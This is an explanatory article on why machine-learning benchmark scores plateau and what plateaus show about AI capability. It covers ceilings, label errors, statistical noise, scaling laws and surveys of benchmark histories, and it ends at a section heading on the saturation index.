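# Benchmark saturation and plateaus as evidence about AI capability

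## What a benchmark plateau is, and what people infer from it

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The tasks may be photographs to label, exam questions to answer or bugs to repair in a computer program. On many benchmarks the best scores rose quickly and then hardly moved, and this flat stretch is called a plateau. Many people take the rise as a sign that methods were improving and the plateau as a sign that those methods had reached their limit. Both are reasonable first guesses, but either can be wrong, because a score depends on the test and the people running it as well as on the model.

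### How a benchmark works

Benchmark builders usually start with a collection of examples with known answers and split it into a training set and a test set. A model learns from the training set, then answers the test set, and the scoring rule compares its answers with the official ones. The split matters because a model that had already seen the test examples could get full marks from memory and still be useless on anything new. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt summarizes the rules in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems): "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

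The usual score is accuracy, the share of test examples the model gets right. The error rate is the share it gets wrong, so 99% accuracy means a 1% error rate. The best-score curve shows the highest score anyone had reported by each date, so it can rise or stay level but never fall.

Hardt's textbook with Benjamin Recht, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), traces the practice back to 1959, when Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe trained a recognizer on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other ten and got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow used the same split and cut the error to 41.7%. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7%, about twice the 15.7% error of human readers, and decided that the field needed larger and better datasets. Perhaps fewer than twenty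 copies of Highleyman's data circulated. A best-score curve for this benchmark would flatten well short of human performance, mostly because so few people used the data.

Five later datasets recur throughout the research on plateaus:

- MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing in its most common version.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, a size given in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016), in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships.
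- ImageNet, in the version that most researchers mean by the name, has over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories and comes from the yearly contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*.
- MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced, is a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice material for real exams.
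- SWE-bench, from the paper *SWE-bench* (2023), asks a language model to fix 2,294 real problems that users and developers had reported in 12 open-source Python projects.

These benchmarks have very different histories. The best MNIST models now reach about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 digits, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) notes that language models exceed 90% on MMLU. On SWE-bench, the best model of 2023 solved 1.96% of the problems. Most later scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024 after engineers filtered out faulty ones.

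### Two inferences

The first inference people draw from a plateau is that the current method is exhausted. Public claims that AI has "hit a wall" often take this form. The argument for it is decent. Many capable people have strong reasons to beat the record and have stopped beating it, so the method probably can't be improved much further. But this holds only if people are still trying, the test leaves room for a higher score, and the test is fine-grained enough to detect an improvement.

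In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that the best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, after much larger early gains. OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset, which the trend in scores alone could not show.

The second inference is that a new method is better than earlier ones because it beat their record score. This inference depends on the unstated assumption that nothing except the method changed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes beating the best existing score as the main justification that machine learning researchers offer for a new algorithm. The practice was already drawing complaints in 1995. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* recounts a workshop talk that year in which Lorenza Saitta attacked a popular collection of datasets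 for encouraging dull papers, each reporting a slight variation on a known method and a slight gain.

Both kinds of reading have influenced funding, though accounts of the history differ. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces an "AI winter", a long slump in interest and funding, partly to poor results on a US defense agency's speech benchmark in 1987. Hardt and Recht give nearly the opposite account, in which funders had already grown wary by the mid-1980s. The agency's program manager, Charles Wayne, then proposed shared test data as a way to get research funded again, because sponsors could measure progress for themselves. In both accounts, a neural network beat all its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin in 2012 and helped set off the deep-learning boom.

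### Ceilings, saturation and stagnation

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, distinguish three shapes of benchmark progress curve: continuous growth, growth followed by a long halt, and a long halt followed by a burst. Plateaus are hard to interpret because the third shape can look just like the second until the burst arrives.

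To judge how much further scores on a benchmark can rise, one needs to know its effective minimum and maximum, which are rarely 0% and 100%. Ott and colleagues point out that on a test with two equally common answers, random guessing gets 50%. Some official answers may also be wrong, so a model loses marks for answering those questions correctly. The ceiling, which nobody has measured for most benchmarks, is the highest score a faultless model could be expected to get, given wrong labels, ambiguous questions and broken tasks.

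The human score is a poor substitute for a benchmark's ceiling. The often-quoted human error rate on ImageNet, 5.1%, counts an answer as wrong when the official label is not among the five best guesses. It comes from one annotator, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second annotator, with less practice, got 12% wrong. In 2015 researchers relied on the 5.1% figure to announce that their model had surpassed human performance, but a later and more careful comparison, which Hardt and Recht also describe, found that only models from 2020 matched the strongest human labeller. Much of the difficulty came from the 118 dog breeds. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best models now meet or exceed the human baseline on both ImageNet and MMLU, but this does not mean they have reached the ceiling.

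A plateau can mean saturation or stagnation. In saturation, the top models are so near the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. In stagnation, scores have stopped rising below the ceiling, because methods have stalled or because researchers have moved on. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction with a statistical test. It calls a benchmark stagnant if the differences between its top models are no larger than chance would produce, and saturated if those models are also close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. The definition leaves out human performance, since models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

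True ceilings are mostly unknown, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score that any model has achieved as a stand-in. The leading model is therefore at the "ceiling" by definition, even if it gets 30% of the questions right. They acknowledge that a cluster of models at a low score doesn't show that a task is solved, and that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart in practice. Their index is best read as a measure of whether a benchmark still separates models, not why it fails to.

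### Why a curve goes flat

Ott and colleagues give three possible causes of a long halt in benchmark progress: scores have reached the benchmark's ceiling, researchers have lost interest in it, or technical capability has stopped improving. Work by Akhtar and colleagues adds a fourth, that the test is too noisy or coarse to distinguish between models.

If scores have reached the ceiling, most of the remaining "errors" are due to faults in the test. An audit can show this by having experts review the questions that models fail and check whether the official answer or the grading program is correct. Even then, the ceiling may remain uncertain. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Models had already reached 80.3%, above the ceiling near 70% that this estimate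 might suggest. This is partly because the broken tasks include some with tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, as well as some with tests that reject correct work.

A test can also run out of resolution while there is still plenty left to solve. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined the ten best systems on SWE-bench Verified as of September 2026. Their scores lay within 3.6 percentage points of each other, with at most 1.4 points between neighbours, whereas the statistical test in the study needs a gap of about 6.3 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Yet for 91% of the tasks at least one of the ten had succeeded, well above the 76–80% that each managed alone. (Stricter tests would reject some of those successes, so the 91% is probably generous.)

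Researchers can identify this cause by working out the margin of error from the individual results and, where possible, scoring the same runs more finely. Dong and colleagues did so with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. By contest score, its top ten models fell into three distinct groups. When the same runs were scored only as a pass or a fail against the median human contestant, all ten models tied.

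Loss of interest, one of the four causes, is easy to overlook. A benchmark's best score cannot rise if nobody submits a better model. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Dong and colleagues collected 57 model announcements from seven laboratories, and the last to include the benchmark appeared in April. After that, a flat line provides little evidence about what new models can do. Researchers surveying score histories can catch this by counting how many results are reported each year as well as looking at how high they are. Running current models on the neglected test is a more direct check.

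In the remaining case, the method really has stalled. This is the only one of the four cases that supports the first inference, and it is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence against the other three. The best evidence comes from controlled reruns, in which researchers give the old method more data, more computation or better settings and see whether the score improves. Case histories also help, since they record what happened when a new method arrived. Even a well-supported finding that a method has stalled applies only to the time it was made. Akhtar and colleagues note that later changes in a model's design or training may raise scores on a stagnant benchmark again.

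### Why a curve rises

The leaderboard that MNIST's creators kept shows how easily a gain can be credited to the wrong thing. In February 1999 it listed a simple nearest-neighbour method, which labels a digit by finding the most similar training images, at 2.4% error and a three-layer neural network at 2.95%. This doesn't show that nearest neighbours beat neural networks, because only the nearest-neighbour result used images that had been straightened to remove the slant of the handwriting. On unstraightened images, that method's error was 5.0%. Straightening also cut the error of a smaller, two-layer network from 4.7% to 1.6%, well below the nearest-neighbour method's 2.4%. Straightening the images reduced error more than switching between these methods did.

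A better method is only one possible cause of a rise in benchmark scores. To isolate its effect, researchers have to compare models trained with the old and new methods on the same data, with the same amount of computation and equally careful tuning.

More data or more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model) can raise a score without any new idea. Bledsoe suspected this in his experiment with Highleyman's characters. He had 50 alphabets and guessed that good recognition might need 1,000. For large modern models, a full set of controlled reruns would often cost too much, so researchers instead fit statistical models to the results of many systems of different sizes and dates, and estimate how much of the gain is associated with scale.

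A third cause is the training recipe, meaning the schedule, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model as it learns) and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples). On the 1999 leaderboard, adding distorted copies of the digits cut the error of LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network, from 0.95% to 0.8%. Researchers can detect this cause by training an old design with a modern recipe and measuring how much of the supposed advance it recovers.

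Leaked answers can raise scores without any gain in ability. The simplest form is contamination, in which test questions or their answers appear in the training data. Hardt compares it to a weaker student cramming for the exam. A subtler form is adaptive overfitting, in which researchers try many variants on the same test set and keep whichever scores best, so their choice becomes fitted to that test. New questions written to the same specification can reveal both, provided they are no harder. Researchers can also probe for contamination by checking whether a model can recite test material it should never have seen.

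Lastly, the evaluation may have changed. A language model on SWE-bench works inside a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code wrapped around it. The research group Epoch AI judges that the scaffold determines the score as much as the model's own ability does. In the announcements that Dong and colleagues studied, only a third of the agent results were comparable with those for the same laboratory's previous flagship model, meaning that both used the same benchmark, version, subset and testing software. Running both models again under one fixed setup would solve this. Without that, the rise from 1.96% in 2023 to 80.9% in early 2026 is not really a single trend, because the first score is for the original 2,294 problems and the second is for the 500 kept after filtering. The 79-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much models improved, though they certainly improved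 enormously.

Several of these causes can affect the same benchmark at once, some raising scores and others lowering them. When OpenAI investigated the slow progress on SWE-bench Verified, it found tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores. It also found that every leading model it probed could reproduce some of the problems or their published fixes, which probably raised scores.

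## Why a bounded score flattens even when a model keeps improving

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model that improves at a steady pace must gain fewer points each year as it nears the top. How soon the flattening begins, and how much progress can go unseen, depends on how hard the questions are, how many labels are wrong, how large the test is and how quickly errors shrink with compute. A short formula describes each effect, and invented numbers are enough to show roughly how large it can be.

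### Ability and difficulty

Psychologists developed item response theory for human exams, to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Researchers now treat language models as the candidates and benchmark questions as the exam. The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model, which *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) sets out for this use. The chance that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

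P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are both measured in log-odds, so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose that all questions are equally hard, and that a model starts three units of ability below their difficulty and gains one unit a year. Its yearly scores are 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. The next year adds 3 points and the year after that only 1. Progress seems to speed up and then slow down, although ability rises at a constant pace. The slope of the curve is P × (1 − P), where P is the score as a fraction, so the score rises by about 25 points per unit of ability at the midpoint and by fewer than 5 at a score of 95%.

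Real questions differ in difficulty, and the spread changes the shape of the curve. The table shows the same steady improvement on three illustrative tests. In the middle column, difficulties are spread evenly from −6 to 6. In the last column, half the questions have difficulty −4 and half have difficulty 4.

| Year | Ability | All equally hard | Evenly spread | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
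| 1 | −3 | 5% | 25% | 37% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 42% | 48% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 58% | 52% |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 67% | 56% |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 75% | 63% |
| 8 | 4 | 98% | 82% | 75% |

With an even spread, the score climbs by about 8 points a year through the middle of the range, because each year the model can answer a new batch of questions. With two clumps, it gains only 4 points between year 3 and year 5, then 12 in the final year. Ott and colleagues found the same pattern of a long halt followed by a burst among real benchmarks, but here it comes entirely from the choice of questions. An observer in year 5 would see a plateau near 50% and would probably conclude that the method had stalled.

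Benchmarks do vary a lot in this respect. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), estimated difficulties on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, ran from −2.06 to 5.67 with a median of 0.41. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a common pattern in which most capable models soon solve a large share of the questions, while a small hard tail stays unsolved for a long time and does much of the work of separating the top models. (Epoch AI's combined index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced, applies the same logistic curve to whole benchmarks, with a slope that reflects the spread of difficulty in each.)

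The assumption that ability rises steadily has some empirical support. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic models to results from 6,612 copies of language models, saved at various stages of training, on 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Estimated ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so if compute grows by a constant factor each year, ability should rise by a constant amount each year. The largest of these models had only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result may not hold for the much larger models that set records today.

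The one-parameter model is also too simple because it assumes that all questions separate strong from weak models equally sharply. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that statistical tests rejected this assumption on all eight benchmarks examined. The two-parameter model therefore multiplies θ − b by each question's discrimination, which varied about tenfold within each benchmark. For example, the chance of success on a question with discrimination 3 rises from 5% to 95% over about two units of ability, while a question with discrimination 0.3 needs about twenty. Models also differ in which questions suit them, so a single ability number is at best a useful summary.

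*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of progress that accuracy did not reflect. The researchers tested OLMo2-7B, an openly published language model, at points throughout its training on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. On 500 randomly chosen questions, accuracy did not rise consistently over the last 30% of training. The researchers also used the two-parameter model to estimate OLMo2-7B's ability from the 500 questions that were most informative at each stage, and that estimate kept rising until the end of training.

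The comparison changed both the questions and the scale, so either might explain the difference. Hofmann and colleagues' averages over six models and six benchmarks help separate the two effects. They measure how consistently each curve rose during training, with 1 meaning that it never fell. With 500 questions, the average was 0.79 for plain accuracy on a random selection, 0.85 for ability estimated from a random selection, and 0.88 for ability estimated from chosen questions. Most of the improvement therefore came from estimating ability. With only ten questions, nearly all of it came from choosing the questions, which raised the average from 0.48 to 0.76.

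Choosing questions helps because very easy ones provide little information. At equal discrimination, a question that a model gets right 99% of the time is about one twenty-fifth as informative as one it gets right half the time. The ability estimate helps because it gives more weight to questions with high discrimination. Converting percentages into log-odds would not have been enough, because a score that is flat as a percentage is also flat in log-odds, even though the conversion stretches the top of the scale.

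### Wrong labels

Wrong labels lower the ceiling, and *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) derives how much they change a reported score. If a share K of the test examples have wrong labels, then

reported accuracy = (1 − K) × accuracy on correctly labelled examples + K × chance of matching a wrong label

Suppose 6% of a benchmark's labels are wrong and the model never matches a wrong one. A perfect model would then score 94%. A model with a true error of 4% scores 0.94 × 0.96, or about 90%. If its true error falls to 1%, it scores 0.94 × 0.99, or about 93%. It now makes a quarter as many mistakes, but its reported error has dropped by less than a third, from 9.8% to 6.9%.

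The wrong labels shrink the measured gain only slightly, from a true 3 points to 2.8. They mainly distort proportions, such as the share of remaining mistakes that a new model has eliminated, which is often the useful measure near the top of the scale. They also distort estimates of ability derived from scores. On the log-odds scale, the true improvement in this example is 1.4 units and the apparent one about 0.4.

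One can solve the formula for true accuracy, but the answer is sensitive to K. Suppose a model scores 92%. If 6% of the labels are wrong, its true error rate is 2.1%. If only 4% are wrong, its true error rate is 4.2%, twice as high. An audit of the labels therefore has to be quite precise to support claims about the best models.

The chance of matching a wrong label is usually small, but it can be large if the model learned from data with the same mistakes or memorized the answer key. A score well above the ceiling implied by the label errors is therefore a reason to distrust either the score or the estimate of K.

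The same arithmetic can show that label errors are not what limits scores. *TamilEOT* (2026) tests whether a system can tell that a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. Labels were 99.3% accurate on the 62.3% of examples where two sources agreed, and 93.5% accurate on the rest, which gives a ceiling of about 97.1%. The best model scored 86.13%. The ceiling is an estimate based on one listener's judgement of 197 clips, three of which the listener got wrong at first. But the best score is about 11 points below the ceiling, so an error of a point or two in the estimate would not change the conclusion.

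### Uncertainty that no model can remove

Even with perfect labels, the input may not contain enough information to determine the answer. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any predictor could achieve from a given input. Suppose a tenth of the digits in a test are so smudged that each could be a 1 or a 7, and the rest are clear. If the writer meant a 1 in 70% of the smudged cases, the best policy is to answer 1 for all of them and be wrong in the other 30%. The Bayes error for the whole test is then 3%, and the ceiling is 97%. More training cannot raise that ceiling, but sharper photographs of the digits could.

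Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes a related limit for tasks in which a model writes its answer. He calls it the reliability ceiling and defines it as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

X is the input and Y is the target answer. H(Y), the entropy of Y, measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone sees the input. I(X;Y), the mutual information, measures how much of that uncertainty the input removes. An R* of 1 means that the input determines the answer.

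The proof that no model can beat this ceiling uses a standard result, the data processing inequality. A model turns the input into an internal representation and then into an output. Each step can lose information about the target answer but cannot add any. The output therefore cannot carry more information about the answer than the input did, whatever the model's size or design.

Tasks with the same R* can have very different accuracy ceilings, so R* should not be read as a maximum score. Suppose a yes-or-no task has equally common answers, and the input points to the right one 90% of the time. The best possible accuracy is 90%, but R* is only 0.53. In another such task, the input determines the answer in 53% of cases and gives no clue in the others. R* is again 0.53, but the best possible accuracy is about 77%, because the model must guess on the remaining 47%.

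Majumdar splits the gap below 1 into two parts, which is more useful for thinking about plateaus. One part comes from facts missing from the input, such as the rest of a codebase or a document the model could look up. The other comes from matters of taste, where no further fact would settle which answer is correct. Search tools or a fuller prompt can shrink the first part, so a benchmark's effective ceiling may rise when the rules allow them.

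To see whether real benchmarks reflect such ceilings, Majumdar compared top scores in code, mathematics, question answering and writing, using the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues. All the mathematics benchmarks whose leading models scored about the same had nearly perfect top scores. On most of the seven writing benchmarks, the leading models also scored about the same, but well below the maximum. He says this suggests that there is context no model can resolve. The evidence hardly supports a stronger claim, because the models might share a weakness that a later method will fix, and the index also rises when a test is small and its scores are noisy. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe R* directly, so his comparison does not establish where any of the ceilings lie.

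### Chance and the size of the test

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its builders could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool and asks how far the score might move with a different draw. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of that movement, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

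where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. At 90% accuracy on 500 questions, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is 1.3 points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the plausible range runs from 87.4 to 92.6%. With 10,000 examples, as in MNIST's test set, the standard error is 0.3 points and the range 89.4 to 90.6%.

The difference between two models' scores includes the noise in both. If both models score around 90% on 500 questions, an analyst who compares only their totals needs a gap of about 3.7 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Miller recommends comparing them question by question instead, because models tend to find the same questions hard and much of the noise cancels out. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the required gap falls to about 2.6 points. In Miller's own example, which uses the same correlation, a benchmark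 needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference.

These figures are calculated as if the questions were independent, and that assumption can be badly wrong. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, asks many questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands a passage may get several wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP was about three times as large.

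Noise hides progress most easily where the logistic curve has flattened. In the illustrative test with equally hard questions, a year's progress near the top raises the score from 98.2% to 99.3%. If you compare total scores on 500 questions, a gap must exceed about 1.4 points to be statistically significant, so this 1.1-point gain would be too small. The same gain would be clearly significant on a test of 10,000 questions.

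Chance also affects the best-score curve because the curve keeps only the luckiest results. Suppose ten models each have a true accuracy of 90% on the pool of possible questions, and their results on a 500-question test are independent. The best of the ten will score about 92% on average, so the record at first rises without any improvement in the models. After that, a new model with a true accuracy of 91% will usually fall short of the record, even though it is better than all ten. The effect is smaller in practice because real models face the same questions and share some of the luck.

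### Steady returns that look like a plateau

The way errors shrink with compute can flatten a curve too, even far from any ceiling. Researchers often describe the relationship as a power law with a floor:

error = floor + A × compute^(−α)

Reducible error is the error above the floor, and each doubling of compute cuts it by the same proportion. With an illustrative exponent α of 0.15, halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times as much compute.

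Suppose the floor is 5% and the reducible error starts at 20%, for a total error of 25%. Multiplying compute by 100 lowers the total to 15%, and multiplying it by 100 again lowers it to 10%. If we subtract the floor and plot the remaining error against compute, with both axes logarithmic, the data form a straight line. On a linear compute axis, however, the first 10-point gain takes up the leftmost 1% of the axis and the next 5-point gain takes up the rest, so almost anyone would call the curve a plateau.

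Plotting against time can mislead in the same way. If compute grew fourfold every year in this example, the reducible error would fall by 19% every year, but the score would rise by 3.8 points in the first year and only 0.6 in the tenth.

An exponent of 0.15 is in a realistic range. Majumdar cites a fit for language models in which the reducible loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.348 and with the amount of training data to the power 0.366. If compute is proportional to parameters times data and a developer balances the two well, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.18 for compute, so halving the reducible loss would take about 50 times as much compute.

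Truong and colleagues describe the usual way to connect loss to benchmark scores, which is to predict loss from compute with a power law and then convert it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The curve is flat at both ends, so a weak model's loss can improve for a long time while its score stays close to chance, which is 25% on a four-option test. At the high end, the score may flatten because the loss is near its floor, because the curve has levelled off, or both.

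A model can also stop improving because it is too small or has too little training data. In the scaling law that Majumdar derives, the scarcer of model size and data limits performance, and increasing the other brings almost no improvement. The derivation relies on strong assumptions about the structure of the training data. If it is roughly right, though, a developer who enlarges a model without finding more data could reach a plateau that is only weak evidence about the method's potential.

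The floor is also hard to estimate while the curve is still falling. In the example, total error fell from 25% to 15% as compute grew by the first factor of 100. A power law with an exponent of about 0.11 and no floor fits those two points as well as the law with a 5% floor. After the next factor of 100, it predicts an error of 9%, against 10% for the law with the floor. Compute has then grown ten-thousandfold, and the two forecasts still differ by only one percentage point, although only the law without a floor leads to a perfect score.

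### Small gains per step and long tasks

Many practical tasks consist of a long series of steps. Suppose that a model completes each step correctly with probability p, that its mistakes are independent of one another, and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. To find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, set p^H = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H × ln p = ln 0.5, and so

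H = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes tasks of about 7 steps half the time. At 99% accuracy per step, it can complete tasks of about 69 steps half the time, and at 99.9%, about 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a score on single steps, which a 500-question test could easily miss, but it makes the tasks the model can complete half the time about ten times longer.

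In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this argument to suggest that short-task benchmarks can give a false impression of slowing progress. To test how models behave over many steps, they designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

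When they had no room to reason before answering, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first step. A benchmark of single steps would have given them nearly equal scores. Over many turns, the larger models remained accurate for clearly longer. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. By the formula, that corresponds to an average step accuracy of no more than about 95.5%, well below its accuracy on the first step.

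The reason is that step accuracy declined as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made all of those answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that the model has difficulty with long inputs. When they inserted mistakes, accuracy fell further, and the drop grew with the share of mistakes. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to err after seeing its own errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters largely overcame the problem with long inputs but not self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

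The researchers also measured how many additions leading models of 2025 could complete in a single reply with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy had been the same at every step, those lengths would correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. GPT-5 would then be less than 0.2 percentage points more accurate per step than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it could handle a task about 18 times as long.

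These results support the argument's main point, that very small differences in accuracy can matter a great deal, but they also show that the formula forecasts poorly. It overstates task length when one mistake makes others more likely. It can understate task length when a model notices and corrects its errors, as an agent can often do in real work by running a program and reading the error message. Adding numbers from a list is also much simpler than most work, and Sinha and colleagues say that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

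### Why the score alone cannot settle the matter

Each of these mechanisms can hide progress, but the arithmetic does not show that a plateau on a nearly solved benchmark probably hides progress. The worked examples assumed an improving model and derived a flat curve from it. An observer starts from the flat curve, which a model that has stopped improving would also produce.

Suppose the record on a 500-question benchmark rises from 465 correct answers to 468 in a year. If 30 of the labels are wrong and the models never match them, the highest possible score is 470, and genuine mistakes have fallen from 5 to 2. If all the labels are right, mistakes have fallen from 35 to 32, which is proportionally a much smaller improvement. Two equally good models could also easily differ by three answers through luck. The scores fit all three explanations, so the plateau could be hiding progress, but the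 scores alone can't establish that it is. Choosing between the explanations would require checking the labels and testing both models again on more questions, preferably harder ones.

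## Surveys of how benchmark scores rose and flattened

The score histories of hundreds of benchmarks together can show how often scores flatten and on what kinds of test, though a single history is rarely enough to show why progress stopped. In one large survey, Ott and colleagues mapped record scores in computer vision and language processing from 2008 to 2021. In another, Akhtar and colleagues measured how tightly the best language models' scores clustered on 60 benchmarks around the end of 2025. Both surveys found that flattening was common, but the share of benchmarks counted as flat depends heavily on how the researchers defined "flat".

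### A map of 3,765 benchmarks

Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results from published research. They sorted the tasks into a hierarchy and worked out whether a higher or lower number was better for each measure. This gave them 3,765 benchmarks covering 947 tasks, about two-thirds of them in computer vision and the rest in language processing.

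Only 51% of these benchmarks had results from three or more dates. To compare the shapes of best-score curves, the researchers required at least five results over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the total. Some benchmarks use several measures, so the 654 produced 1,079 curves.

To put the curves on a common scale, the researchers filled in each one day by day, carrying the last record forward until a new one replaced it. They then rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1, and resampled every curve to the same length. Finally, they grouped the curves by shape with a self-organizing map, a type of neural network that places similar items close together.

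| Shape of curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little improvement | 378 | 35% |
| Little improvement, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Steady growth was the largest group, and the commonly described pattern of a quick rise followed by a long plateau fit only about a third of the curves. Of the 619 curves in the two groups with a long flat stretch, 241, or 39%, later had a burst. This share can't be read as the probability that a current plateau will end, because some of the other 378 curves may have risen after the data stopped, and the five-result minimum excluded benchmarks where progress halted almost at once. Still, it suggests that a flat stretch is fairly weak evidence that a method is exhausted.

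The groups are rough because every curve had to go into one of the three, however poorly it fitted. Ott and colleagues concluded that gains on particular tasks usually follow no clearly identifiable pattern. They also resampled the curves to a common length, so a benchmark that levelled off after six months can look the same as one that took six years. "Early" therefore means early in a benchmark's recorded history, and the counts don't show how many months a typical benchmark lasted.

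Missing results are another problem. To estimate their number, the researchers picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read a sample of 365, of which 14 reported a new record. At that rate, about 291 papers in the full set would contain records, while Papers With Code had captured records from 95, or about a third. Because the sample included only 14 such papers, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 54%. Missing results can make a rising curve look flat or make several steps look like one sudden burst. In defence of the data, Ott and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which most of the papers missing from the site had few citations.

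The survey also shows that researchers neglected many benchmarks. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. From 2019 onwards, many language benchmarks across a wide range of tasks had no new records or no new results at all. Many of those scores may have stayed flat for lack of attempts to beat them.

### Why the last result cannot serve as the ceiling

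Since the true ceilings of most benchmarks were unknown, Ott and colleagues measured progress between the first and last recorded results. They defined the relative improvement at each step as

r = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

Suppose the records on a benchmark are 60, 75, 78 and 80%. The total gain is 20 points, and the three steps make up 75%, 15% and 10% of it. These shares would be the same whether the true ceiling were 81% or 99%, because the calculation always counts the last record as 100% of the progress. Shrinking shares can therefore make a benchmark look nearly used up when it isn't.

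Now suppose that a new model scores 95%. The total gain becomes 35 points, and the steps become 43%, 9%, 6% and 43% of that gain. The old plateau is now a pause before a burst, although none of the earlier results has changed. The rescaling that Ott and colleagues used for their three groups has the same weakness, so a curve's group can depend on when the researchers downloaded the data. They carefully labelled the second group "saturation/stagnation", without claiming to know which it was.

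One alternative is to fit a growth curve to the records and estimate where it will level off. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) does this with results from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The fitted curve levels off at 94% on MMLU and at 92% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On HumanEval, a programming test, it levels off at 104%, above the maximum possible score of 100%. The paper treats this as a sign that HumanEval had not yet saturated.

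A fitted limit is at least not tied to the latest record, but it only shows where the current trend is heading. If a method has stalled at 80% on a test with a ceiling of 97%, the records and the fitted curve will both level off near 80%.

### The saturation index

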